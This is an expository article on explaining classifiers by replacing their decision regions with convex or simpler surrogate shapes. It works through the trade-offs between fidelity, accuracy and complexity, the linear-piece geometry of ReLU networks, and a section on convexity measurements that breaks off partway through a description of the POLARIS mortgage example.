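# Explaining a Model by Replacing Its Decision Region with a Convex or Simpler Shape, and What the Replacement Costs in Accuracy

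## Decision regions and the ways to simplify them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a bank's classifier sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and an image classifier picks one of a thousand labels for a photograph. Developers usually train a classifier on examples. The result is often a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, and it rarely comes with a rule that a person can read.

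Explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, includes methods that supply a rule afterwards. These methods replace the classifier with a simpler object, such as one linear inequality, a range for each input variable, or a short list of if-then conditions. This object, called a *surrogate*, describes what the classifier does, but it rarely matches the classifier on every input.

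A *decision region* is the set of all inputs to which a model gives the same answer. It is easiest to picture when an input consists of two numbers, as in the parking task that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use as the running example in *PREMAP*, a method for analysing neural networks. A square holds four parking lots, one in each quadrant, and a small network takes a position in the square and predicts the lot. The network thus divides the square into four decision regions, one per lot. With thirty input features, the input space has thirty dimensions and can't be drawn, but the definition is the same. A decision region is one kind of "preimage", the term used in the literature on verifying networks for the set of inputs that a network maps to a chosen set of outputs.

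### The vocabulary of shapes

A set is *convex* if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, expresses this in symbols by requiring that, for any x₁ and x₂ in the set and any θ between 0 and 1, the point θx₁ + (1 − θ)x₂ is also in the set. A disc, a triangle and a filled rectangle are convex. A crescent is not, because the segment from one tip to the other leaves the shape. Two separate discs, taken as one set, are not convex either.

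The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the set. The hull of a crescent fills in the hollow, and the hull of two separate discs fills in the gap between them.

A *half-space* consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, so one linear inequality describes it. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. A *box* gives each feature its own interval ("age between 30 and 45, income between 20,000 and 50,000"), and in the plane it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A *polytope* is the region in which several linear inequalities all hold. In the plane it is a polygon without dents, and each inequality contributes one side, or *facet*. Zhang and colleagues use the word only for bounded regions and call the unbounded ones polyhedra, but all these regions are bounded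 when every feature has a minimum and a maximum.

Half-spaces, boxes and polytopes are all convex. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, explain why in terms of logic. Joining conditions with "and" takes the intersection of sets, and an intersection of convex sets is always convex. Joining them with "or" takes a union, which can have dents, holes or separate parts even when each set is convex. The decision regions of a trained network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) are unions of convex pieces.

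### Inner, outer and best-fit shapes

Listing those pieces would in principle describe the region exactly, though a list of a million pieces would explain little to a reader. Listing them also becomes impractical for large networks, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because each piece corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) starts from the same difficulty and, like *PREMAP*, approximates the region with shapes that lie inside it or enclose it.

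A replacement shape can wrongly include points outside the region or omit points inside it.

An *inner approximation* lies wholly inside the region, so it may leave out parts of the region but includes nothing outside it. Being in the shape is therefore a sufficient condition for the model's answer. If a box lies inside the "approve" region of a bank's model, the model approves every applicant in the box. An applicant outside the box could be approved or rejected. *PREMAP* and other verification work use the name under-approximation, and the aim is to make the shape's volume as large as possible.

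An *outer approximation* contains the whole region and may include points beyond it. The model rejects every applicant outside the shape, but may accept or reject an applicant inside it. A good outer approximation has a small volume.

A *best-fit approximation* minimises total disagreement with the model and tolerates errors of both kinds. It usually agrees with the model more often than an inner or outer shape of similar simplicity, but it lacks their guarantee. For a particular applicant, it supports only a statement about frequency, such as "the model gives this answer to 93% of the applicants in this shape".

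### A square with a quarter missing

A small example illustrates all three. The inputs are points (x, y) distributed uniformly over a unit square. The model answers B when x and y both exceed ½, and A everywhere else. The region of class A is therefore the square without its upper-right quarter, an L-shape with area 0.75. It is not convex, because the segment from (½, 1) to (1, ½) crosses the missing corner.

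The convex hull of the L adds a triangle from the missing quarter, bounded by the straight line from (½, 1) to (1, ½). The triangle's two short sides each have length ½, so its area is 1/8. The hull therefore differs from the model on 12.5% of inputs, all of which it wrongly includes.

No convex shape inside the region has an area above 0.5. If C is any convex shape inside the L, then C and the missing quarter are convex sets that do not overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a straight line with C on one side and the quarter on the other. The centre of the square is a corner of the missing quarter, so it lies on the quarter's side of the line or on the line itself. We can therefore slide the line towards the quarter, without turning it, until it passes through the centre, and C will still be entirely on its own side. Every line through the centre cuts the square into two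 halves of area 0.5, since a half-turn about the centre carries each half onto the other. C lies within one of these halves, so its area is at most 0.5.

Several shapes reach that limit, including the box x ≤ ½ and the triangle x + y ≤ 1. Each has an area of 0.5, which is two-thirds of the region's 0.75, and differs from the model on 25% of all inputs.

For the best fit, keep the slope of that triangle's long side and move the line outwards, so that the surrogate becomes x + y ≤ t with t somewhere between 1 and 3/2. It now wrongly includes a triangle of area (t − 1)²/2 next to the centre. It still omits two small triangles, one at the end of each arm of the L, with a combined area of (3/2 − t)². The total disagreement is

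$$D(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{2}-t\right)^2 .$$

Its derivative is 3t − 4, so the minimum is at t = 4/3, where D = 1/12, or 8.3%. The half-plane wrongly includes about 5.6% of inputs and wrongly omits about 2.8%. No other half-plane has a lower disagreement. At the ends of the range, t = 1 gives the largest inner shape, with 25% disagreement, and t = 3/2 gives the convex hull, with 12.5%.

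| Surrogate for region A | Wrongly included | Omitted | Total disagreement | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle x + y ≤ 1 (inner) | 0% | 25% | 25% | 66.7% |
| Half-plane x + y ≤ 4/3 (best fit) | 5.6% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 96.3% |
| Convex hull, x + y ≤ 3/2 (outer) | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| The whole square (smallest outer box) | 25% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Two boxes: x ≤ ½, or y ≤ ½ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

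In the last row, two boxes joined by "or" reproduce the region exactly, so the model in this example is not complicated. The loss in the other rows comes entirely from requiring a single convex shape. Explaining class B instead would also have avoided the loss, because its region is a single box.

*On the Beer index of convexity and its variants* (Balko, Jelínek and colleagues, 2014) defines the *convexity ratio* of a set as the area (or volume) of its largest convex subset divided by that of the whole set. This ratio is the upper limit found in the proof, the largest fraction of the set that a single convex shape inside it can cover. For the L, it is two-thirds. Finding the largest convex subset of a polygon is called potato peeling, and *Peeling potatoes near-optimally in near-linear time* (2014) is one of several papers on doing it fast.

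The *Beer index* takes less computation because it can be estimated by sampling. It is the probability that the segment between two random points of the set stays inside the set. In the L, a segment can leave the region only if one endpoint lies in the upper-left quarter and the other in the lower-right, which happens with probability 2/9, and half of those segments pass on the wrong side of the centre. The Beer index is therefore 8/9, so a region can pass a random-segment test 89% of the time while no convex shape inside it covers more than 67%. Balko and colleagues note that the Beer index is never smaller than the square of the convexity ratio, so the square root of a sampled index gives an upper limit on coverage, although for the L this limit is loose (94%). They also prove that in the plane, for regions without holes, the index is at most 180 times the ratio. The corresponding statement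 fails in three dimensions, where they construct a set that contains the segment between nearly every pair of its points but has no convex subset with any volume, so a high score on a segment test is weak evidence that one convex shape will suffice.

### Fidelity, accuracy and coverage

Three quantities describe how good a surrogate is, and it is easy to read one as if it were another.

- *Fidelity* is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which surrogate and model give the same answer.
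- *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model, or a surrogate, gives the correct answer.
- *Coverage* is the share of the original region that lies inside the surrogate shape.

Fidelity compares the surrogate with the model and takes no account of the truth. Accuracy compares either of them with the truth.

The table shows that coverage and fidelity can differ. The whole square has full coverage but only 75% fidelity, and it is worthless as an explanation because it amounts to "the model always answers A". The inner triangle has the same fidelity but is informative, since the model answers A at every point inside it. If the model's region for A filled 99% of the square, the whole square would reach 99% fidelity and still explain nothing. Some researchers therefore compute fidelity separately for each class, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods. For example,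 the half-plane x + y ≤ 4/3 agrees with the model on 96.3% of the inputs in class A but only 77.8% of those in class B.

Papers also use different names for these measures. According to *Unifying VXAI*, some authors use "fidelity" for a single rule's precision, which is the share of inputs inside the shape that get the answer in question. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), which presents a method that produces interval rules, calls that same quantity "confidence" and uses "coverage" for the share of all test inputs that satisfy the rule. The inner triangle's coverage is 50% by that definition and 66.7% by the one used here, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of.

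A surrogate's fidelity to a model does not determine the surrogate's accuracy, even when the model's accuracy is known. Suppose there are two classes, the model is 95% accurate, and the surrogate agrees with it on 90% of inputs. Let k be the share of inputs on which the model is wrong and the surrogate disagrees with it. The surrogate is right on these inputs because there are only two classes. It is also right wherever the model is right and the two agree, which is a share of 0.95 − (0.10 − k) = 0.85 + k. Its accuracy is therefore 0.85 + 2k. Since the model is wrong on only 5% of inputs, k is between 0 and 0.05, and the surrogate's accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

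At the upper end, the surrogate is as accurate as the model. It corrects all of the model's mistakes but makes the same number of new ones elsewhere, so it gives a different answer on one input in ten. Someone who checked only the two accuracy figures would wrongly conclude that the surrogate matches the model perfectly. A surrogate can also be more accurate than the model. If the true border in the square example were the line x + y = 4/3, the half-plane would be 100% accurate and the model 91.7%. The half-plane would then misdescribe the model on exactly the inputs where the model errs, which may be the inputs one most wants to understand.

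Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, guard against this by testing the quantities separately. They look for simple rules that reproduce three large networks, each of which reads a labelled table and predicts the missing labels of further rows. A rule counts as faithful only if its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's, its predicted probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, and its answers agree with the network's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. It must also pass an intervention test that preserves only the parts of the network specified in the rule. For two of the networks, the best rule passed on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets. For the third, the accuracy gap of 4.5 points was by itself too large. Their results also show why separate tests are needed. All three networks are about 86% accurate, yet the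 rule that comes within about a point of one network's accuracy loses 33 points on the internal representations of another.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. It is zero when two sets of answers match no more often than their class frequencies would produce by chance, and one when they always match. In the square example, kappa separates the two surrogates with equal fidelity, giving the whole square 0 and the inner triangle 0.5. The half-plane, with a fidelity of 91.7%, scores 0.77 and would just miss the cut-off. The cut-off is a convention, as Biloš and colleagues say of all their cut-offs, but the half-plane's score shows how much of a fidelity above 90% can come from one class being common.

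The same gap between fidelity to the model and accuracy appears when the output is a number instead of a class. Here the measure is R², the share of variance that a fit reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against those outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. So the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the directly fitted linear model. The network's advantage lay in the 8% of variance in its outputs that the surrogate missed. This is one dataset with one small network, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

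Fidelity also depends on the stated distribution of inputs. The hull in the square example agrees with the model on 87.5% of uniformly distributed inputs. If all inputs came from the triangle that the hull wrongly adds, its fidelity would be zero. Eshbaugh measured a milder form of this effect on California house prices, with a network trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.289 in the lowest tenth of incomes. In the highest tenth, the fit was still about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted real prices more accurately than the network did, whereas in the middle range it had been less accurate.

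### Agreement against complexity

The square example had an exact answer, at the cost of a second box. For real models the question is how much extra description each gain in agreement is worth, and most work on surrogates writes it as one objective. Let f be the model, g a candidate from a family 𝒢 of readable surrogates, and Ω(g) a measure of complexity such as the number of inequalities, rules or tree levels. Then choose

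$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \Pr\big[g(x) \neq f(x)\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(g),$$

where λ sets the price of one unit of complexity. The first term is one minus the fidelity. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, state the goal in this form, with room for other measures of faithfulness and simplicity.

In the square, let Ω be the number of inequalities an explanation uses. "Always A" uses none and disagrees with the model on 1/4 of inputs. The half-plane uses one and disagrees on 1/12. The two boxes, x ≤ ½ or y ≤ ½, use two and disagree nowhere. The total of disagreement plus λΩ is lowest for the two boxes when λ is below 1/12, for the half-plane when λ is between 1/12 and 1/6, and for "Always A" when λ is above 1/6, even though "Always A" explains nothing. The data don't determine λ, which reflects how much detail a reader will tolerate.

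The number of inequalities is also a crude measure of readability. A single inequality that mixes hundreds of features is only one facet but is still hard to understand, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out about linear models in general in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model around one input and minimises the sum of unfaithfulness and complexity. For text, the complexity term rules out explanations with more than a set number of words. They add that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible unless it is the complete description of the model. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over decision trees, a small surrogate tree reached a fidelity of 0.921 to a much larger ensemble of trees. A deeper tree would have agreed with the ensemble more often but produced longer rules.

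Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, replace the weighted sum with two separate conditions. A surrogate must come within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate achieves on a chosen set of inputs, and its complexity must not exceed a limit κ. A weighted sum always returns some surrogate, however poor, but sometimes no surrogate meets both conditions. In the square, with a tolerance of 5% and a limit of one inequality, no explanation of the model exists, because the best half-plane disagrees with the model on 8.3% and the boxes are too complex. Returning no explanation seems more honest when a reader will treat any result as a true account of the model. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, adds criteria beyond fidelity and simplicity, including that similar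 inputs should get the same explanation and that an explanation should cover enough examples.

The remaining way to simplify the region is to explain the model over a smaller set of inputs. Fossemò and colleagues call an explanation global if it holds over all the inputs the model is meant for, and local if it holds within some distance of a particular input. Within 0.2 of the point (0.75, 0.45), the only border of the L is the line y = ½, so the half-plane y ≤ ½ matches the model perfectly. Over the whole square, the same half-plane omits the upper-left quarter, so it disagrees with the model on 25% of inputs.

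## What shape the regions of a trained network have

The L-shaped region in the square example came from a one-line rule written by hand. In a trained network, the weights determine the shape of the regions. For a network of ReLU units, the derivation takes a few steps.

### From weights to linear pieces

Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron is "on" if the result is positive and "off" otherwise. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off for that input.

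Now fix one pattern and ask which inputs x produce it. In the first layer each neuron's sum is a linear function of x, so "this neuron is on" is one linear inequality and "this neuron is off" is its opposite. With the pattern fixed, every first-layer neuron outputs either its sum or zero, and both are linear in x. The sums in the second layer are therefore linear in x as well, and the same reasoning carries through to the last layer. In symbols, let W_l and b_l be the weights and constants of layer l, and let D_l be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Starting from A₁ = W₁ and d₁ = b₁,

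$$A_l = W_l D_{l-1} A_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = W_l D_{l-1} d_{l-1} + b_l ,$$

and neuron i of layer l is on exactly where the i-th entry of A_l x + d_l is positive.

The inputs with the chosen pattern satisfy one linear inequality per hidden neuron, so they form a polytope. Inside this polytope, called a *linear piece*, the network computes a single linear function. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) treats the inequalities as a linear program, so a standard solver can check whether any input produces a given pattern, and for many patterns none does.

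The output scores are also linear within the piece, so requiring class c to have the highest score adds one linear inequality for each other class. These inequalities define a smaller polytope that contains the inputs that have this pattern and are classified as c. The decision region of c is the union of these polytopes over all patterns.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its inputs are points (x, y) in the unit square, its hidden neurons output h₁ = max(0, ½ − x) and h₂ = max(0, ½ − y), and it classifies a point as A if h₁ + h₂ is positive and as B otherwise.

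| h₁ | h₂ | Linear piece | h₁ + h₂ inside the piece | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x < ½, y < ½ | 1 − x − y | A |
| on | off | x < ½, y ≥ ½ | ½ − x | A |
| off | on | x ≥ ½, y < ½ | ½ − y | A |
| off | off | x ≥ ½, y ≥ ½ | 0 | B |

Three of the four pieces belong to A, and together they form the L from the earlier example, except for points exactly on its border. Each piece is convex, but their union is not.

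A region can also consist of separate parts. Suppose the neurons are instead h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₂ = max(0, y − x), and the network answers A if their sum exceeds ½. Exactly one neuron is on at every point off the diagonal, and both are off on it, so two activation patterns fill the square. Under one pattern, the network answers A where x − y > ½, which is a triangle in the lower-right corner with area 1/8. Under the other, it answers A in the matching triangle at the upper left. A convex shape inside the region of class A must stay within one triangle, so it covers at most half of the region. The region's convex hull has an area of 3/4, three times the region's own area. The region of class B is the diagonal band between the triangles, and it is convex even though it includes points on both sides of the diagonal.

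### Reading off the pieces and walking between them

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) use this geometry in an explanation method called OpenBox. They prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, and that the network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one for each polytope. To explain one input, OpenBox runs it through the network, records the pattern and multiplies out the matrices. This gives the linear classifier that the network applies everywhere in that input's polytope. In the table above, the point (0.25, 0.25) gets weights of −1 on both features, while (0.25, 0.75) gets −1 on x and 0 on y.

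OpenBox makes no approximation, so its fidelity is 100%. Chu and colleagues compared it with LIME on small networks that tell two types of clothing apart in 28-by-28-pixel images, using 600 test images for each pair of types. OpenBox reproduced the networks' probabilities exactly. LIME's local models deviated from them somewhat on ankle boots against bags and badly on coats against pullovers, where the border between the classes is more complicated. OpenBox also gave an image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations in about half the cases, because the two often lie in the same piece.

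OpenBox describes the whole network by collecting the patterns that occur in the training data. A network with 22 hidden neurons and two inputs could have 2²² patterns, or about 4.2 million, but 20,000 training points produced only 266. The clothing networks, with ten hidden neurons each, produced 78 and 23 of 1,024 possible patterns.

Chu and colleagues trained a version of the coat-and-pullover network with sparse, non-negative weights, and a single piece of it held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Inside that piece, one linear inequality separates the two answers. The half-space it defines is a simple surrogate that agrees with the network on at least 98.4% of the training images, however many other pieces exist. The network was very small, and the figure applies only to inputs that resemble the training data.

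*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026; method first presented in June 2025) uses the pieces to explain why a network gave one answer and why it didn't give another. To explain why it gave an answer, the method lists the inequalities that define the piece and the class, then discards any that the others already imply. An inequality is redundant if the maximum of its left-hand side, subject to all the others, stays within its limit. In the first row of the table, 1 − x − y > 0 is discarded because it always holds when x and y are both below ½. The remaining explanation is "A, because x < ½ and y < ½".

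To answer "why not", the method first checks whether the other answer occurs anywhere in the same piece. If it doesn't, the method searches neighbouring pieces. Crossing one facet switches one neuron on or off, so the search flips one entry of the on/off pattern at a time, then two, and so on, until it reaches a piece where the other answer is possible. The explanation consists of the inequalities that had to change. For example, at (0.25, 0.25) in the two-neuron network, the answer is A. Flipping either neuron alone leads to another A piece, and flipping both leads to B, so the explanation for why the answer is not B names both x < ½ and y < ½. From (0.75, 0.45), a single flip is enough, and the explanation is y < ½.

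The search minimizes the number of flips rather than the size of the change to the input. The point (0.49, 0.49) is about 0.014 from the B region but needs two flips, while (0.9, 0.01) is 0.49 away and needs one. An applicant who asks what to change to get a loan would care about the distance.

### Why the exact description is rarely readable

The main obstacle is the number of pieces, which can reach 2ⁿ for n hidden neurons. Having few inputs and correlated neurons keeps the actual number lower. For example, four lines cut a plane into at most 11 pieces, not 16. Woods and colleagues still consider listing every piece generally infeasible, even for small networks. Their walk avoids a full list when the other answer is nearby, but in the worst case it visits every pattern. With 1,000 neurons, 1,000 patterns are one flip away, 499,500 are two flips away, and about 166 million are three flips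 away.

Rewriting the network doesn't shorten the list of pieces. Villani and Schoots prove that every deep ReLU network is equivalent to one with only three hidden layers, if some weights may be infinite. Their construction stores the pieces explicitly, with two neurons in the third layer for every piece and output. For the 266 pieces that OpenBox found, that layer would need 532 neurons for a single output score, while the original network had 22 neurons in total.

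Each piece also takes many numbers to describe. It has one inequality per hidden neuron and one per rival class, and each inequality has a coefficient for every feature. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons, ten classes and thirty features has 1,009 inequalities and 30,270 coefficients per piece, before redundant inequalities are removed. Listing a polytope's corners instead is practical only for a handful of features, since even a box in thirty dimensions has more than a billion corners. Images are a partial exception, because a reader can view 784 pixel weights as a picture. Chu and colleagues could recognise the collar of a coat this way.

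Woods and colleagues have not tested their explanations on users, and they concede that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying, because the constraints are numerous and complex. For the same reason, verification methods often settle for one simple shape inside the union of pieces (see "One convex shape proved to lie inside the region").

### Dents and holes in pixel space

A network's weights can produce a region that is scattered and full of holes, as the two-triangle network shows. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied whether training produces such regions in image classifiers. They could often join two images of the same predicted class by a nearly straight path of images that all kept the label. This is evidence that each region is largely connected, but a connected region can still have holes, as a ring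 does.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes in decision regions in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. A region is *simply connected* if it is in one piece and any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc and the L are simply connected, but a ring is not. Every convex set is simply connected, but a simply connected set need not be convex, as the L shows.

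Their test takes four images to which a classifier gives the same label, joins them into a loop by paths that keep the label, and tries to fill the loop with a surface that also keeps it. The algorithm starts with a surface made of weighted averages of the four images. If a sampled point on it has a different label, the algorithm splits the surface into four patches, moves any wrongly labelled new points back into the region, and repeats. Once a patch is smaller than half a grey level per pixel, only its corners need the right label. Swaminathan and Akgün ran this on six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with one loop per class for each classifier, and the algorithm filled all 6,000 loops.

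The same data show that most regions have dents in all six networks. Every point on the first surface is a weighted average of images in the region, so in a convex region the first attempt would always succeed. It succeeded for 41.5% of loops in Swin-T, the highest rate among the six networks, and for 6.5% in DenseNet-121, the lowest. Since each loop belongs to a different class, at least 58.5% of Swin-T's regions and 93.5% of DenseNet-121's are not convex in pixel space. The true shares may be higher, because one successful loop doesn't prove that a region is convex.

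The dents can be shallow. In two smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, another image collection, about 82% of the sampled points on the first surface kept the label, compared with about 7% in untrained networks of the same design. The algorithm filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. Training seems to make regions much more regular, but the comparison is imperfect because the untrained networks gave almost every image the same label, and Swaminathan and Akgün had to shift those networks' scores to get enough regions to test.

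The evidence against holes does not rule out small ones, because the algorithm checks labels only at sampled points. When Swaminathan and Akgün sampled two finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had a different label. They also tested the algorithm on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed smaller holes. Loops through a few images of each class also cannot detect a separate part of a region if none of those images lie in that part.

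The absence of holes is only weak evidence that a convex surrogate will fit a region well. A long, winding corridor is simply connected, but a convex shape inside it covers only one short stretch.

### Convex regions in the last layer

The picture changes if the shape is drawn in representation space, using a network's internal activations as coordinates instead of the inputs. In the last hidden layer, the regions of a standard classifier are always convex, and the proof is short. Let z be the vector of activations there. The output layer computes a score a_k = w_k · z + b_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

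$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} .$$

All classes share the denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. The model therefore predicts class k exactly where (w_k − w_j) · z + (b_k − b_j) > 0 for every other class j. Each condition defines a half-space, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. With K classes, the region is a polytope with at most K − 1 facets.

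Both two-neuron networks illustrate the result. In terms of h₁ and h₂, the L is the half-plane h₁ + h₂ > 0, and the two separate triangles are the half-plane h₁ + h₂ > ½. The triangles show that convexity in a late layer can depend on activations that never occur. One triangle maps to points such as (0.8, 0) in the (h₁, h₂) plane and the other to points such as (0, 0.8). The midpoint (0.4, 0.4) lies in the half-plane, but no input produces it, because the two neurons are never on together.

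### Measured convexity in earlier layers

Regions in the layers before the last need not be convex, and the reason for expecting them to be comes from cognitive science. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent concepts as regions in a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or sweetness. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) quotes his definition of a natural property as a convex region of a single domain in such a space. If two shades count as red, every shade between them should count as red too. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors based the claim on experiments about how people divide up colour space and on the ease of learning convex regions. Tětková and colleagues also note that if people classify things by the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex.

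The hypothesis has critics, and whether a set is convex depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, a point is "between" two others when it lies anywhere in the box they span, and the only convex sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Such a box can't represent a correlation like "older children are taller". Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, replace convex sets with star-shaped ones and add a way to represent correlations. A set is star-shaped if it has one or more central points from which the straight segment to every other point in the set stays inside it. The L is star-shaped, with its lower-left quarter as the centre.

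Tětková and colleagues tested the hypothesis on neural networks with two scores, computed for each class in each layer. For the *Euclidean score*, they take pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the class and place ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their activations. They run these points through the remaining layers and record the share that the network assigns to the same class. For the *graph score*, they link every data point to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest route between two members of the class, and record the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. The graph score allows for data that lie on a curved surface, where a straight segment would pass through space that contains no data.

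The Euclidean score is a more lenient version of the Beer index, because it gives partial credit for a segment that lies only partly inside the region. A high Euclidean score is therefore even weaker evidence than a high Beer index that one convex surrogate is enough.

The tests covered five kinds of data:

- photographs in 1,000 classes
- movement recordings from wrist sensors, in four levels of activity
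- recordings of ten spoken digits
- newsgroup posts on 20 topics
- microscope images of eight types of blood cell

Each network had first learned general features from unlabelled data (*pretraining*). Tětková and colleagues measured it at that stage, with only a linear output layer added, and again after *fine-tuning*, which trains the network itself on the labelled classes. Both scores were well above the level for random labels throughout, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the movement network before fine-tuning, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to the guaranteed 100% at the last. In the text network, it rose mainly in the second half of the layers. The graph score stayed below 100% even in the last layer, possibly because some classes consist of several clusters. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* reviews a separate line of work that also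 finds that a dataset's shape becomes simpler from layer to layer.

Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes that are more convex after pretraining are easier to learn during fine-tuning. They compared each class's convexity score with its recall after fine-tuning, the share of its true members that the network recognises. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, each with a margin of 0.06. They call this association strong, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between classes. The analysis also pools all five kinds of data, even though the scores are not directly comparable between them.

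These numbers come from the 2023 preprint. A later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, and Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, announced it by saying that more convex regions make a model better at learning a specialist task. That is true as a weak tendency, but the preprint's numbers don't support using convexity to predict how well a network will learn a particular class. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity also correlates with how closely image networks match human behavioural data.

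### What the choice of layer costs

How much accuracy a convex surrogate loses depends on the layer in which it is drawn. For the L-shaped region, the best half-plane in x and y disagrees with the model on 8.3% of inputs, while the half-plane h₁ + h₂ > 0 disagrees on none. In a large image classifier, most regions are non-convex in pixel space, but every region is exactly a convex polytope in the last layer.

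An invertible linear layer, with or without an added constant, keeps convex sets convex and non-convex sets non-convex, so any change in convexity comes from the non-linear steps. Such a layer can still turn a box into a tilted parallelogram. Whether a shape can be described by a separate interval for each coordinate therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike whether it is a polytope.

Describing a region by the activations of a late layer makes it harder to read. In the two-neuron network, h₁ + h₂ > 0 translates back into "x < ½ or y < ½", which is easy to follow. But the photograph network of Tětková and colleagues has 768 activations in its last layer and 1,000 classes, so describing one region takes up to 999 inequalities with about 767,000 coefficients in total. Each activation is computed from the pixels through twelve layers and has no agreed name. For a ReLU network, translating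 such a polytope back into inputs gives the same union of linear pieces that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

Whether this matters depends on the use. A program that monitors a network can check whether the current activations lie inside the shape without interpreting the coordinates (see "A polytope for safe text inside a language model"). A loan applicant needs a condition on income or age, so the shape has to be described in the input space, including its dents.

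## One convex shape proved to lie inside the region

A bank may tell a rejected applicant that a debt-to-income ratio of 30% would have led to approval. This is one point in the "approve" region, and if the region has a dent nearby, a ratio of 29% could still be refused. A range in which every value leads to approval is more useful. Such a range is an inner approximation of the region, and several methods use a solver to prove that it contains no exceptions.

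### A triangle of approved mortgages

Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*, describe a tool called POLARIS that finds such ranges for rejected applicants. Their main example is a network that predicts whether a mortgage applicant will default. It has 21 input features and 1,000 ReLU neurons in five layers. For each rejected application, POLARIS works as follows:

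1. It chooses which features may change. For mortgages, these are two out of five: interest rate, credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and property type. The other 19 features keep the applicant's values. There are ten possible pairs, and POLARIS tries each one.
2. It looks for a small change that flips the answer. Starting from the original application, it repeatedly nudges whichever of the two features has the steeper effect on the output, until the network approves.
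3. It takes the linear piece that contains the changed application. The on/off pattern gives 1,000 inequalities, and one more keeps only the approved applications. With two numerical features free, the result is a polygon.
4. It adds connected polygons. For each neuron, a solver checks whether any approved application lies on the side of the polygon where that neuron switches. If one does, the approved part of the neighbouring piece touches this one, and POLARIS adds it. The search continues from each new polygon until there are no more to add or the total reaches a limit, which was 100 in the main experiments.
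5. It grows a triangle inside the union of these polygons. It starts with a random triangle in one polygon and shifts the corners by tiny random steps, accepting only steps that enlarge the triangle and keep it inside the union. For more than two features, it can grow a simplex (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle) or a box.
6. It discards triangles that are too narrow to leave a margin for error, such as 25 points of credit score in either direction. From the remaining triangles, it returns the one closest to the original application.

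The check in step 4 is necessary because the network may reject everyone on the side that two neighbouring pieces share, in which case their approved parts don't touch.

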